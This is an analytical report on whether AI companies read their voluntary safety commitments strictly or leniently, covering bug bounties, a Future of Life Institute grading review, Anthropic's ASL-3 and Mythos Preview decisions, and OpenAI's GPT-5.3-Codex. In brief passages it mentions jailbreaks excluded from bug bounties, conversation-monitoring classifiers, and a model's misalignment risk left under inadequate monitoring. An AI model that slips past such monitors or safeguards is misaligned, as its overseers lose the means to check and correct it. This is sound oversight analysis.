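In the study, two researchers separately scored every company using the same detailed criteria, and they disagreed on 117 of 480 scores. Ambiguous wording in the companies' promises was one of the main causes. The researchers had no product to release, so people can evidently read such promises differently even without a commercial motive.

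Some companies chose readings that suited them. Meta had promised to share information with governments and other companies, and it claimed to have done so by publishing material that anyone could read. The researchers gave no credit for this because they took the promise to mean sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

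Bug bounties also show how a company can keep a vague promise without achieving much. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman told the publication that even a scheme with many exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". All three companies passed the White House study's test on including AI in their bug bounties, so the study's scores may understate how often companies interpreted their commitments leniently.

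### The July 2026 review

In a Future of Life Institute review of more recent conduct, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades cover much more than safety policies, including military contracts and whistleblower protection, so they are weak evidence about discretion. The review's finding on pledges to pause is more relevant. Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, and four of those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own. The fifth was xAI, and the review found no procedure in its framework linking a threshold breach to a release decision.

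Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades carefully, especially as the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential and sets no fixed weights. The institute's position matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new policies.

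The review and the study of revisions suggest that companies often loosen their promises, but they mostly found amendments, not lenient readings. A company that can rewrite an inconvenient rule has less need to read it leniently, so lenient readings could be rare even in an industry that is steadily lowering its standards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biology ratings

The best-documented strict decision came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Obsolete. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but could not rule this out.

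Anthropic described its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as precautionary, which slightly overstates how voluntary it was. Its policy put the burden of proof on the company, so once it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, it had little choice. Anthropic had more discretion earlier, when it judged the test results. It had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 and could have tried to argue the same for Opus 4, so this case counts as a "strict reading".

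The protections were burdensome. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It also added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about weapons. The classifiers used a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

But Anthropic had prepared for these burdens, and it limited the new safeguards against misuse to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard's coverage of insiders, which made a strict reading even less burdensome.

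OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution. It went further than Anthropic in one respect, because OpenAI's framework would have allowed it to wait for stronger evidence. It later took the same approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic did more than its policy required when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, generally available. Instead, it gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the model's runs cost less than $50.

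The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, as Anthropic stated. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from the policy two months earlier, so it made one of its most cautious release decisions about a danger that its best-known safety policy no longer mentioned. It gave up general sales of its best model for a time and has not published an estimate of what that cost.

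The decision is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to hold back a product. Releasing the model to everyone would also have complied with the policy, so the decision is not evidence that the policy works. It is also not strictly a case of interpretation, because Anthropic was not applying a rule.

A critic accused Anthropic of interpreting another rule leniently for the same model. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those covered in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. Anthropic treated the model as publicly deployed by 7 April, the day it announced Project Glasswing. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that some partners had received access well before then, so the discussion was due earlier.

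The dispute depends on what "publicly" means for a model that the public cannot use. If giving selected organisations access on 7 April was a public deployment, then giving other selected organisations access in March, for example, would seem to be one too. Anthropic could answer that a confidential trial with a few partners is not public until the company announces it. That is a more natural reading than Google's claim that a model open to all its free users was only "experimental", and the finding is "not shown".

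Anthropic eventually found a way to sell a more powerful successor. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Fable 5, released for general use in June, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security.

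### Are companies strict only when it is cheap?

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued, in a passage quoted by Gallagher, that companies would easily discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic accepts that his company faced real pressure, but does not believe it led to any unreasonable decisions.

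If the critics are right, companies would read their rules strictly when they already have the required safeguards and leniently when they do not. The better-documented decisions about dangerous capabilities only partly fit this prediction.

| Decision | Could the company already meet the requirement? | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapons | Yes | Strict |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Yes | Strict |
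| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | Yes | Strict |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment | No | Lenient |
| Opus 4.6, automating research | Partly | Arguably lenient |
| Mythos Preview, hacking | Not for a general release | Stricter than its policy |
| Astra, hacking | No | Strict about the threshold, less so about the halt |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the most telling case because OpenAI was both strict and lenient about the same model at the same time. It was strict about hacking, where it had safeguards ready, and lenient about misalignment, where its monitoring was not yet adequate.

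Mythos Preview and Astra are harder for the critics to explain, because in both cases the company delayed or restricted a valuable product when the safeguards were not ready. The companies may have done so because hacking ability is unusually easy to demonstrate. A working attack on a browser is hard to dispute, whereas there is no agreed test of whether AI can replace a junior researcher. Companies may therefore be strict when the evidence is clear, and not only when the safeguards are cheap. OpenAI also had to account for a recent attack on another company when it delayed Astra.

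Anthropic's decisions about AI research fit the critics' explanation better. The company was arguably lenient about Opus 4.6, when crossing the research threshold would have imposed new duties, and strict in November, when meeting the new threshold no longer required particular safeguards.

Even when a strict reading would be easy to follow, companies do not always adopt it. Google already had test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but waited 22 days to publish them. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and most are known through the companies' own accounts. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers could also see the decisions that companies never announced.
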